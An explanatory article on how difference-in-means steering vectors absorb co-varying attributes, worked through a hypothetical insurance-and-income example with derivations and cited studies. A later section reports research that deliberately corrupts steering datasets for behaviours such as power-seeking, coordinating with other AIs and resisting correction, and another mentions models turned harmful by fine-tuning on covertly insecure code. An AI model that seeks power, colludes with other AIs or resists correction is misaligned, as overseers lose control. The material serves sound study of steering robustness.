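# Do steering vectors isolate one concept? Difference in means when attributes co-vary

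## Steering vectors and the health insurance example

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity. Adding it to that activity while the model runs, or removing it, changes the text the model produces. For example, the text may become more cheerful, or the model may refuse fewer requests. To compute a steering vector, researchers usually record the model's internal activity on texts that contain a concept and on texts that do not, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025), a study of how language models represent gender, calls this the most widely used method.

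Subtraction captures every difference between the two groups of texts, and the groups rarely differ in only one way. For example, in descriptions of US patients with and without health insurance, the insured patients will also tend to have higher incomes. A vector computed from those texts may represent insurance, income, or a blend of the two, and we can't determine which from the subtraction alone.

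### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the lists for a token and the tokens before it to compute an update, which it adds to that token's list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Geometrically, it is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Cyberey and colleagues use only the last token's activation, as most studies do, because it can include information from all the earlier text.

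The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. In its simplest form, moving an activation along that direction makes the concept more present in what the model computes next, and moving it the opposite way makes the concept less present. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis as an important assumption behind much of the work on intervening in models. The averaging recipe does not test this assumption. Any two averages have a difference, so the recipe returns a direction for any two piles of text, even two random ones.

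### The formula

The labelled texts from which someone computes a vector form the extraction set, and the attribute that the vector should represent is the target concept. Write h(x) for the activation of text x at the chosen layer. With n₁ texts that have the concept and n₀ texts that lack it, the difference in means is

v = (1/n₁) Σ h(x) over texts with the concept − (1/n₀) Σ h(x) over texts without it

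In a two-dimensional example, suppose two insured patients' profiles have activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two uninsured patients' profiles have activations (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2). Their difference is v = (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5.

### Adding and removing the vector

To steer by addition, an engineer replaces each activation h with h + c·v, where the number c sets the strength. If a new profile has the activation (7, 1), then adding v twice gives (13, 9), which is further towards the insured side. A negative c pushes towards the uninsured side. The engineer usually tries several layers and strengths and keeps the combination that works best. Wu and colleagues found that models followed their instructions less well as the strength increased, whichever method had supplied the vector.

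Removal needs one more tool, the dot product: multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. For h = (7, 1) and v = (3, 4) it is 7×3 + 1×4 = 25. Dividing by the length of v gives 5, which is how far h extends in the direction of v. The projection of h onto v is the arrow of that length pointing along v, and here it happens to be (3, 4) itself. Subtracting the projection leaves (4, −3), whose dot product with v is zero. The activation now has no component along v at all, while everything at right angles to v is as it was. In general,

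h′ = h − ((h·v)/(v·v)) v

The dot product h·v also works as a detector on its own, because a text with a high value resembles the texts that had the concept.

The effect of removing a steering vector varies considerably between models. Cyberey and colleagues asked eight models to name the gender of the person in a sentence, and measured bias as the gap between the probabilities of a female and a male answer (the root mean square over all sentences, so zero means no gap). After they removed the component of the activations along a difference-in-means vector at a single layer, the score fell from 0.50 to 0.05 in Ministral-8B, but only from 0.65 to 0.60 in Llama-3.1-8B. Their paper also proposes a weighted variant of the method as an attempt to improve on plain averaging.

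Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It equals 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For (7, 1) and (3, 4) it is about 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. If the same recipe, applied to high and low earners, gave an income vector of (4, 3), its cosine with the insurance vector (3, 4) would be 24/25, or 0.96. Removing the insurance direction would then shrink the income vector from length 5 to length 1.4, which would also remove most of the income information along it. A cosine that high could be chance in two dimensions, but in a few thousand dimensions two randomly chosen directions almost always have a cosine close to 0, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a high value.

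### Where the method came from and how it compares

Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023, which subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of a contrasting prompt. Nina Rimsky and colleagues averaged such differences over many contrasting pairs and called the result contrastive activation addition. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used the difference between two averages as a probe (a classifier applied to activations) to separate true statements from false ones. Wu and colleagues credit the formula above to Marks and Tegmark, as do Cyberey and colleagues.

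AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, gives the broadest comparison of difference in means with other methods. It covers 500 concepts (the paper's example is the Golden Gate Bridge), with 144 training texts for each, and uses two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It measures detection and steering separately, and difference in means performs very differently on the two.

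Detection is measured by the chance that a method scores a text with the concept higher than a text without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Difference in means averaged 0.942, about the same as a trained linear probe at 0.940. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn without labels to break activations into a large dictionary of features, averaged 0.695.

For steering, a judge model marked each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it read fluently, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so one bad mark drags down the whole. These are the averages:

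| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.894 |
| Finetuning, best and worst variant | 0.741 and 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector that Wu and colleagues introduced | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
| Linear probe used as a steering vector | 0.098 |

Prompting beat the vector by a wide margin, and the margin grew with model size. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference in means scored between 0.16 and 0.32 on both. These are small models from 2024, and the exact gap could be quite different on current systems, but nothing in the trend suggests that a larger model would close it. The probe detected concepts as well as difference in means did but steered less than half as well, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept can still be poor for changing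 it.

In AxBench's extraction sets, GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with each concept, responding to instructions from a genre that suits the concept (prose, code or mathematics). The Gemma model under study wrote the texts without the concept, responding to instructions from all three genres. The two groups therefore differ in which model wrote them, and often in genre, as well as in concept, and the difference in means could contain some of each. A high detection score does not rule this out, since a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914 on the same test. Wu and colleagues include some harder negatives, in which GPT-4o mini uses a related word in another sense, which limits how much the writing model's style alone could raise the score.

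Even if prompting steers better, one reason to use steering vectors is that a prompt changes the output without showing where in the model a concept is represented. Researchers use steering vectors to claim that a particular direction is how the model represents gender, truth, or insurance. The strength of such a claim depends on how closely the vector matches the concept it is named after.

### The running example

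The insurance example and its vector are hypothetical. The extraction set contains short patient profiles, each labeled insured or uninsured. One might read, "Karen is 44, manages a dental office in Denver, has a degree, and has health insurance." Another might read, "Luis is 41, does seasonal farm work outside a small town in Texas, left school at 17, and has no health insurance." A researcher runs a few hundred of each kind through a model, takes the activation at the last token at one layer, and subtracts the uninsured average from the insured average to get the insurance vector.

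The vector has three plausible uses. The researcher can take its dot product with a new profile's activation to see whether the model represents that patient as insured. She can add it while the model drafts a follow-up plan for an uninsured patient, and see whether the plan changes as it would if the patient were insured. She can also remove it, so that the model's advice on how urgent a symptom is does not depend on insurance. If the vector also contains income, the dot product might track wages, adding the vector might make the model treat the patient as richer, and removing it might delete financial information that the advice should take into account.

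In the example, income, education and urban or rural residence co-vary with the target, meaning they are statistically associated with it. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a yearly telephone survey of more than 400,000 US adults, records insurance, income, education and residence for the same people. *Evaluation of A Spatial Microsimulation Framework for Small-Area Estimation* (Von Hoene, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses this survey to estimate local rates of illness, and reduces three of the variables to two values each: with or without insurance, with or without a bachelor's degree, and urban or not. The example uses the same coding. Profiles that follow such records will reproduce whatever associations exist in the population.

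### How strongly insurance goes with income, education and residence

Age is the first difference to address because it would outweigh the others. SHADAC's *Uninsurance Rates for the United States in 2023 and 2024* (2025), which tabulates Census Bureau survey data, reports that 14.0% of people aged 19 to 25 had no insurance in 2024, compared with 0.8% of those aged 65 and over, nearly all of whom qualify for the public Medicare programme. The profiles therefore describe only adults aged 18 to 64.

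*Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026), the newest release from the government's National Health Interview Survey, reports that 12.6% of people in that age group had no insurance between February and June 2026. Among those below the federal poverty level, the figure was 18.4%. The full-year 2025 edition (Cohen and Briones, 2026) shows how coverage varies across the full range of incomes. Its figures are preliminary, but the final ones typically differ by half a percentage point or less. Some people have both public and private coverage, so rows can add up to more than 100%.

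| Family income, adults 18–64, 2025 | Uninsured | Public coverage | Private coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the poverty level | 18.8% | 58.0% | 26.2% |
| 100% to under 200% of it | 21.3% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| 200% to 400% of it | 13.1% | 17.2% | 71.7% |
| Above 400% of it | 4.4% | 7.1% | 90.1% |

People just above the poverty level are almost five times as likely to lack insurance as people in the top income group. Yet four in five of the poorest adults have insurance, mostly public. Low income and lack of insurance are therefore correlated, but far from perfectly. Insured patients with low incomes are easy to find, and they are much more common than uninsured patients with high incomes.

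The insurance vector depends on the reverse breakdown, which is the share of uninsured profiles, and of insured profiles, that describe people on low incomes. Suppose the researcher draws equal numbers of people from the four income groups. The table then implies that about 70% of her uninsured profiles describe someone below twice the poverty level, compared with 47% of her insured profiles. Labelling the profiles by whether the person has private cover roughly doubles this gap, to 78% of those without private cover and 30% of those with it.

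Rural or urban residence is much more weakly correlated with insurance status. Rural Health Research Gateway's *Health Insurance Coverage in Rural and Urban Areas in the U.S., 2023* (2025) reports an uninsured rate, for all ages, of 8.4% in rural areas and 7.8% in urban ones. In a dataset with equal numbers of rural and urban profiles, these rates would make 52% of the uninsured profiles and 50% of the insured ones rural. Private coverage differs more, at 61.8% in rural areas and 68.0% in urban ones. If an insurance vector contained a strong rural component, the population's uninsured rates could hardly explain it.

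The interview survey's main breakdowns are by age, sex, income, race and ethnicity, and state policy on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. They do not include education, so the example assumes that insured people have more schooling on average, as people with higher incomes do.

Those breakdowns also include attributes that nobody deliberately put into the example. Cohen and Briones report that in 2025, 21.9% of Hispanic adults under 65 had no insurance, compared with 8.5% of White adults. They put the rate at 18.1% in states that had not expanded Medicaid and 9.0% in states that had. A profile that gives a patient's first name and home state already gives clues about the patient's ethnicity and whether their state expanded Medicaid.

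## What a difference in means measures when attributes co-vary

A difference in means contains the target concept's direction, plus part of the direction of every other attribute that is more common in one group of texts than in the other. That part grows with the difference in how common the attribute is. This follows from a few lines of algebra, given one assumption about how a model builds its activations.

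### The derivation

Suppose that an activation is a sum of separate contributions. There is a constant b, the same for every text. Each attribute k that the text has adds a direction of its own, f_k. Whatever else distinguishes one text from another is noise, ε, which averages to zero and has no relation to the attributes. If a_k(x) is 1 when text x has attribute k and 0 when it does not, then

h(x) = b + Σ a_k(x) f_k + ε(x)

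This is a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, because an attribute adds exactly the same direction to every text that has it.

Now average over the insured profiles. Every one of them has insurance, so the average contains the insurance direction f_ins in full. If 70% of them describe someone with a high income, it also contains 0.7 f_inc, where f_inc is the high-income direction. The average over the uninsured profiles contains no f_ins, but if 30% of those patients have high incomes, it contains 0.3 f_inc. Subtracting one average from the other cancels b and leaves f_ins + 0.4 f_inc. For any number of attributes,

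v = f_target + Σ g_k f_k + leftover noise

The contamination is the sum of the g_k f_k terms over every attribute k except the target. The gap g_k is the share of texts with attribute k in the group that has the concept, minus the share in the group that lacks it.

An attribute contaminates the vector only if the two groups differ in it on average and the model represents it at the chosen layer. A large gap in patients' education has no effect if the model does not represent education at that layer, because f_edu is then zero. Education also cancels in the subtraction when both groups have the same schooling, however clearly the model represents it.

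A gap of 1 or −1 is the worst case, because the attribute then coincides with the target in every text. The running example has such a gap, since every uninsured profile ends with "has no health insurance" and every insured profile ends with "has health insurance". The vector therefore contains the model's response to the word "no" as well as f_ins. No analysis of these profiles alone could separate the two.

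More data reduces only the leftover noise. Its typical size in each coordinate is σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single profile. This is 0.063σ with 500 profiles in each group and 0.0063σ with 50,000. The income term is 0.4 f_inc in both cases, so the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

Methods for denoising steering vectors can remove noise but leave in attributes that co-vary with the concept. For example, *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) breaks activations into features and keeps only those whose average activity differs most between the two groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the success rate of difference in means on sycophancy from 16% to between 20% and 26%, depending on the number of features kept. The filter would probably keep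 income features when comparing insured and uninsured profiles, because those features also differ between the two groups.

### A table of 1,000 profiles

The following counts are invented, and match the percentages above.

| | High income | Low income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Uninsured | 150 | 350 | 500 |

The income gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If high income means at least twice the poverty level, the survey's gaps are about 0.23 for any insurance and about 0.48 for private coverage, so 0.4 is a realistic size.

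Assume for now that f_ins and f_inc are perpendicular unit vectors, and ignore the noise. The insurance vector is f_ins + 0.4 f_inc. In the same 1,000 profiles, 70% of the high earners and 30% of the low earners have insurance, so if the researcher sorts by income instead, the income vector is 0.4 f_ins + f_inc.

Each vector has a cosine of 0.93 with the direction it should represent, but the two vectors have a cosine of 0.69 with each other, even though the underlying directions are at right angles. In this example, the overlap comes entirely from the choice of profiles. A researcher who saw only the 0.69 might conclude that the model represents insurance and income in overlapping ways.

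Adding the insurance vector with strength c moves an activation by c along f_ins and by 0.4c along f_inc. At c = 2.5, the activation moves by one full f_inc, the whole distance between a low earner and a high earner. If an engineer raises the strength until the model clearly treats Luis as insured, the model may therefore also treat him as a high earner.

Removing the vector takes out some of the income information but not all of the insurance information, because f_ins shrinks from length 1 to 0.37 instead of to zero. The remaining insurance information is easy to miss because the average insured and uninsured profiles coincide after the removal. They coincide because the remaining insurance and income differences cancel out. A comparison of patients with equal incomes still shows the insurance difference.

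### Four attributes, and directions of unequal length

Let the insured profiles also have more people with degrees, with a gap of 0.3, and more urban residents, with a gap of 0.1. (The education gap is a guess, and the urban gap is several times larger than national uninsured rates would produce.) If all four directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, the vector is

v = f_ins + 0.4 f_inc + 0.3 f_edu + 0.1 f_urb

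The vector's length is √(1 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 1.12, so its cosine with f_ins is 1/1.12 = 0.89. The additional attributes lower the cosine only slightly, because small perpendicular components add little to a vector's length.

This result depends most on the assumption that all the directions have the same length. The length of f_k is how far attribute k moves an activation, and there is no reason for it to be the same for every attribute. A patient's income might affect many parts of what the model computes (job, neighbourhood, vocabulary), while insurance affects few. Suppose f_inc has length 3 and the others have length 1. The income term now has length 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the whole vector has length 1.59. Its cosine drops to 0.63 with f_ins and is 0.75 with f_inc. The "insurance" vector is now closer to the income direction than to the insurance direction, although the profiles have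 not changed.

Such a vector can still look like a good insurance detector. If insurance and income are the only attributes and f_inc has length 3, the dot product of v with a profile, leaving out the constant b, is 4.6 for insured high earners, 3.6 for uninsured high earners, 1 for insured low earners and 0 for uninsured low earners. A cut-off halfway between the insured and uninsured averages misclassifies all 300 conflict cases (insured low earners and uninsured high earners). But the vector would do well on AxBench's detection test, which here would rank random pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient. It gets a pair wrong only when the insured patient is a low earner and the uninsured patient is a high earner, which happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of pairs, so it would score 0.91.

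### The same bias in regression

Statisticians call this problem omitted-variable bias. Suppose insurance raises a patient's yearly medical spending by $1,000, and a high income raises it by $500. Someone who regresses spending on insurance alone, using the table's 1,000 patients, will estimate the effect of insurance as $1,000 + 0.4 × $500 = $1,200. The insurance vector follows the same formula, with directions instead of dollar amounts.

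A difference in means is exactly the slope from a least-squares regression of each coordinate of the activation on the label, with no other predictors. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, proves in a post on erasing concepts from activations that the covariance between activations and a yes-or-no label equals the variance of the label times the difference in means. Dividing that covariance by the variance of the label gives the regression slope, so the slope equals the difference in means. In the table, the covariance between insurance and high income is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the variance of the insurance label is 0.25, so the slope is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4, the same as the gap.

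Much of what statisticians know about regression therefore applies to steering vectors. In the spending example, adding income as a second predictor would remove income's share of the bias, but only if someone had recorded the incomes, and the bias from unrecorded attributes would remain. Unlike the bias in that example, which makes a number too large, the bias in a steering vector changes its direction, so adjusting the steering strength cannot correct it.

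### When attributes interact

The derivation assumed that insurance adds the same direction for every patient. This could easily be false. Most insured people below the poverty level have public coverage, and most insured people with high incomes have private coverage, so a model may represent "insured" differently for the two. Let f_int be an extra direction that appears only when a patient has both insurance and a high income. The 1,000 profiles then give

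v = f_ins + 0.4 f_inc + 0.7 f_int

because 70% of the insured patients have high incomes. Balancing the set, with 250 profiles in each cell of the table, removes the income term but still leaves f_ins + 0.5 f_int. That is a compromise between the effect of insurance for low earners, f_ins, and its effect for high earners, f_ins + f_int. It is exactly right for neither group, and changing the mix of incomes would change the vector again. With interactions there is no single insurance direction to find.

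The contamination remains when the additive assumption fails. Write m for the average activation of one cell of the table. For any activations whatsoever, the difference in means equals

0.7 × (m for insured high earners − m for uninsured high earners)
+ 0.3 × (m for insured low earners − m for uninsured low earners)
+ 0.4 × (m for uninsured high earners − m for uninsured low earners)

The last line compares uninsured patients with other uninsured patients, so it can't measure an effect of insurance. It is zero only if there is no income gap or the model responds the same way to rich and poor uninsured patients.

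The insurance and income directions can also overlap within the model, if it learned in training to associate insurance with wealth. In that case f_ins has an income component, and the vector would include it even if the profiles were perfectly balanced.

### Why a classifier's weights behave differently

The weights of a linear classifier trained on the same profiles also give a direction, and researchers sometimes steer with it. Weights and differences in means measure different things, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

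Haufe and colleagues' simplest example has two measurement channels. Channel 1 records a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). Channel 2 gets as much weight as channel 1, although it contains no brain signal. The difference in means between recordings with and without the signal is (1, 0), because the heartbeat is the same on average in both and cancels. Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) a filter, which extracts a signal, and (1, 0) a pattern, which shows where the signal is present. In another example, the two classes differ only in channel 1, yet the best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 because the noise in the two channels is correlated.

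They also tested how well each kind of vector recovers a known pattern, using 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels. A distractor unrelated to the class made up 60% of each recording, and the signal only 10%. The covariance of each channel with the class label, which is proportional to the difference in means, had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the true pattern. For the raw weights of three classifiers, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.76.

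Adding a filter to an activation changes things unrelated to the concept. In the heartbeat example, adding (1, −1) would lower the heartbeat channel, even though the concept doesn't affect that channel. This could be part of why AxBench's linear probe steered so poorly.

When an attribute is related to the class, as income is to insurance, a classifier's weights can contain less of it than the difference in means does. The distractor in the simulation was unrelated to the class. When coordinates are uncorrelated within each group, linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, divides each coordinate of the difference in means by that coordinate's variance within the groups. In the earlier example, with unit directions and noise of standard deviation 0.3 in every coordinate, the variance along f_ins is only the noise, 0.09. Along f_inc it is 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.30, because each group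 contains both rich and poor patients. The weights are therefore proportional to f_ins + 0.12 f_inc, which has much less income in it than the difference in means, f_ins + 0.4 f_inc. The classifier also picks up noise-cancelling components, and whether the reduction in income outweighs them depends on the model and the data.

Haufe and colleagues warn that when two brain processes are correlated, neither weights nor patterns can separate them. They add that data analysis cannot distinguish a correlation that exists in the brain from one that a badly designed experiment created.

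### The worst-case argument for difference in means

Nora Belrose (2023), writing for EleutherAI, makes a theoretical case for using difference in means anyway. Belrose considers a researcher who does not know exactly which concept the model uses. For example, the researcher labels statements as true or false, but some labels reflect common misconceptions, or the model relies on a concept that only correlates with truth. The researcher wants a direction that is sure to push the model's concept the right way, whatever that concept is.

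The proof assumes that the model reads its concept from the activation h with a linear function, β·h + α, and that this readout predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess. Then β·v must be positive, where v is the difference in means. If it were zero or negative, the readout would on average be no higher for texts with the label than for texts without it, and a constant guess would do at least as well. This holds for the usual loss functions, which are convex and never increase when a prediction moves towards the right label. Adding c·v changes the readout by c times β·v, so the readout always rises when c is positive. Adding any other direction would lower some readout that meets the assumptions.

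In the 1,000-profile example, v is (1, 0.4), with insurance as the first coordinate and income as the second. Suppose the model's readout is β = (−0.1, 1), which mostly tracks income. Adding v raises the readout by −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, while adding the pure insurance direction, (1, 0), would lower it by 0.1. The contaminated vector v is therefore the safer choice if the aim is to move whatever the model uses.

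The guarantee that makes v safe also means that v is not specific to insurance. A readout of income alone, β = (0, 1), predicts insurance better than a constant guess, so the theorem guarantees that adding v raises the income readout too. The researcher in the example wants to know what the model would advise if Luis had insurance and everything else about him stayed the same. For her purpose, the change in the income readout is an off-target effect, and the theorem implies that v has such an effect on every linear readout of any other attribute that helps to predict insurance.

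The guarantee also applies only to the direction of the change, not its size, which could be tiny. It requires a linear readout, but the layers after the edited one are not linear. Belrose's argument is a good reason to expect a difference in means to affect the intended concept, but it does not support naming the vector after that concept.

### Experiments with skewed extraction sets

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) includes a small experiment in which the topic of the texts co-varies with the concept. For ten AxBench concepts, it compares an extraction set with the natural mix of topics to one of equal size that takes about 90% of its examples from a single cluster of topics. The experiment used grand-mean centring, a relative of difference in means that uses the overall average activation as its baseline. The skew cut the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306.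 The resulting vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, which means that topic accounted for 72% of the vector's squared length (the square of the cosine). Removing the topic component using the true topic labels raised the score to 0.583, so that component very likely caused the loss. The skew was extreme by design, and plain difference in means might have been less affected.

Severe gaps can also arise by accident. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. To improve a model's reasoning, a researcher might subtract its average activation on the questions it gets wrong from its average on those it gets right. But if nearly all the mistakes are on questions with the same correct answer, the two groups differ in the correct answer as well as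 in the quality of the reasoning. The vector then approximates the average for one answer minus the average for the other, and steering with it pushes the model towards a particular answer. Using the main direction of variation (the first principal component) instead of a difference in means failed in the same way, because the problem is in the data. Accuracy on entailment questions fell to 44.2% with that vector.

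### Why random errors are less harmful than coordinated ones

The most systematic test of the gap term comes from research on sabotage. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted extraction sets for six behaviours, including power-seeking, wealth-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. Each set has 1,000 pairs, and each pair gives one question with an answer that shows the behaviour and an answer that does not. They computed vectors from 800 pairs and tested them on the other 200, in three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Their steering score is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers.

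They replaced a fraction q of the pairs in three ways. If v is the vector from clean data and u is the clean vector for some other behaviour, averaging predicts the result in each case:

| Replacement for a fraction q of the pairs | Predicted vector | Result in Anderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of random characters | (1 − q) v | Shorter, with almost the same direction |
| The same pairs with the labels swapped | (1 − 2q) v | Much shorter, with a slight turn |
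| Pairs for another behaviour | (1 − q) v + q u | Turned towards the other behaviour |

Random strings are equally random on both sides of a pair, so they have no gap and add only noise to the difference. The vector gets shorter but keeps its direction, and an engineer can compensate by raising the steering strength. Swapped labels are more damaging because each swapped pair cancels a correct one. At q = 0.3 the vector keeps only 40% of its length, though its direction again barely changes. Pairs for another behaviour always have that behaviour on the positive side, which creates a gap of q for it and adds its direction to the vector.

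How far the vector turns depends on how the two behaviours are related. In Llama-3.2-3B, the clean vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for resisting correction had a cosine of −0.67, while those for coordination and power-seeking had a cosine of 0.80. If v and u were equally long, replacing 30% of the pairs would give a vector with a cosine of 0.91 with v in the first case and 0.98 in the second. Anderson and colleagues likewise found that mixing in an opposed behaviour weakened the intended effect and introduced the opposed behaviour. Mixing in a similar behaviour had smaller and less consistent effects on the intended behaviour, and sometimes strengthened it, but it still pushed the model towards the injected behaviour, except in a few cases in the two larger models.

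They conclude overall that steering tolerates corruption of 10% to 20% of the data, but the researcher's insurance profiles fall outside that range. The vector f_ins + 0.4 f_inc has the direction that would result from replacing 29% of pure insurance pairs with pure income pairs. Natural co-variation can therefore be as severe as deliberate corruption.

Two further results match the derivation. When Anderson and colleagues used 8,068 pairs instead of 800, the results varied less from run to run, but corruption did about as much damage. They also replaced the ordinary average with a robust one, the Lee-Valiant estimator, which gives less weight to points far from the centre of the data. This almost completely protected the vector against random strings at up to 30% corruption, and helped against most other kinds of corruption. It could fail when the intended and contaminating behaviours were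 similar. With wealth-seeking data that contained some power-seeking pairs, the robust average moved the vector closer to power-seeking than the ordinary average did, because it treated the genuine data as the outliers.

A robust average is a poor fit for the insurance example because it assumes that the unwanted data are a minority of unusual points. In the table, 70% of the insured patients have high incomes, so the unusual insured patients are the ones with low incomes. An estimator that discarded the minority in each group would leave only high-income insured patients and low-income uninsured ones, and the income gap would rise from 0.4 to 1.

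A vector can steer well without pointing in the right direction. Anderson and colleagues also turned vectors away from the clean direction by adding artificial points to the activations, and steering still worked after moderate turns. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Many directions can therefore increase the same behaviour, and they may differ in what else they change.

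### Answer formats: an earlier puzzle

In the earlier paper *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues found an effect that looks like contamination but that the gap term cannot explain. They steered Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, both now old, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with steering strength. On several sets, steering lowered that preference for almost half of the questions.

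Part of the variation depended on the answer format. On one set about accepting correction, the vector worked better when the target answer was option B, and on one about self-awareness it worked better when the target was option A. Whether the target was "Yes" or "No" also mattered. But Tan and colleagues had randomised the formats in the extraction sets, so A and B were the target equally often, as were "Yes" and "No". The gap for each format was about zero, so the additive formula predicts no contribution from format.

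An interaction would fit these results better, where the same push along v could have a different effect depending on which letter the model has to produce. Tan and colleagues point out that balancing the data cannot fix this, since they had already balanced it. In the insurance example, including equal numbers of rich and poor patients in both groups would remove the income term from the average, but the vector could still work well for one income group and badly for the other.

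## Where the co-variation comes from

The obvious explanation for a contaminated steering vector is "confounded training data". That phrase could mean the extraction set, which the researcher chooses, or the text from which the model learned, which she usually can't change. It also hides two problems that no count of profiles would reveal. Income can get into an insurance vector in four ways:

- The extraction set is unbalanced, so more of the insured profiles describe people with high incomes.
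- The model learned in training that uninsured people tend to be poorer, so it represents a lower income even when a profile mentions only the lack of insurance.
- The model's directions for insurance and income are not perpendicular, so moving an activation along one also moves it along the other.
- The concepts overlap by rule or definition. Medicaid, for example, admits people largely because their incomes are low.

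The additive formula, in which attribute k contributes a_k(x) f_k to an activation, helps distinguish the four sources of co-variation. An unbalanced extraction set affects which texts the researcher averages. A learned association affects the value of a_inc that the model assigns to a text. Overlapping directions affect the angle between f_ins and f_inc. An overlap by rule limits which combinations of a_ins and a_inc can occur.

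### An unbalanced extraction set

An imbalance in the extraction profiles adds the gap term derived in the previous section to the steering vector. Balancing the profiles and recomputing the vector on the same model tests for this, because any component that disappears came from the extraction set.

Contamination that is far larger than the gap, such as a strong rural component in the insurance vector, probably comes from the model.

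### Associations the model learned in training

Take two profiles that differ only in their last words. Both begin "Luis is 41 and lives in Texas", and one ends "and has health insurance" while the other ends "and has no health insurance". An extraction set of such pairs balances every other stated attribute perfectly. But anyone who knows the United States would guess that the uninsured Luis is poorer. By the earlier estimate from survey data, about 70% of uninsured people and 47% of insured people have incomes below twice the poverty level. If a model makes the same guess, and represents a high income in proportion to its probability, the matched pairs give f_ins + 0.23 f_inc. Profiles of real patients with their incomes stated would have given the same vector. (Whether this inference is an error depends on what the vector is for.)

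Some of the clearest evidence of how models pick up such associations comes from fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o write insecure code under instructions to hide the flaws as a malicious actor would. Every example therefore combined the task of writing insecure code with the persona of someone who conceals harm. Models fine-tuned on this code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as educational.

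Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, and its answers on unrelated political topics also moved to the right. These datasets are small and curated, whereas an association between insurance and income would more likely come from the much larger original training data. Still, the results show that a model can learn whatever accompanies the intended content.

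### The same problem in survey experiments

Political scientists have met this problem with human readers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, consider surveys that describe a scenario, change one fact at random and compare the answers. Let Z be the version that a respondent reads, and B(Z) what the respondent then believes about some background feature. The two versions are information equivalent if

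B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent.

If respondents infer other things from the stated fact, the difference in answers combines the effect of that fact with the effects of those inferences. Randomising who reads which version does not separate these effects, because respondents make the inferences after reading.

Dafoe and colleagues predict the form of these inferences with what they call a realistic Bayesian model, which assumes that respondents roughly know which attributes go together in the real world and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Their background beliefs should therefore differ between versions in about the same way as the attributes differ in real data. The 70% and 47% for Luis come from the same reasoning.

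They tested this on 3,080 Americans in July 2015. Respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and was randomly described as either a democracy or not a democracy. They then answered questions about ten background features, such as the country's wealth, religion and trade with the United States. The questions were about the situation ten years earlier, to make respondents less likely to treat the features as consequences of democracy. Answers about all ten features differed between the versions in the predicted direction. Respondents who read about a democracy pictured a country that was richer, more likely to be mostly white and Christian, and more likely to be a US ally.

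Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Asking respondents to consider the situation in the abstract made almost no difference.
- Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences in those features and in closely related ones, but rarely eliminated them. Beliefs about religion, race and oil reserves still differed.
- Letting chance decide the fact worked best. In this version an assassin shoots the president of a fragile democracy, who either survives or dies, and if he dies the army takes over. Because the outcome depends on where the bullet hit, it conveys little about what kind of country this is.

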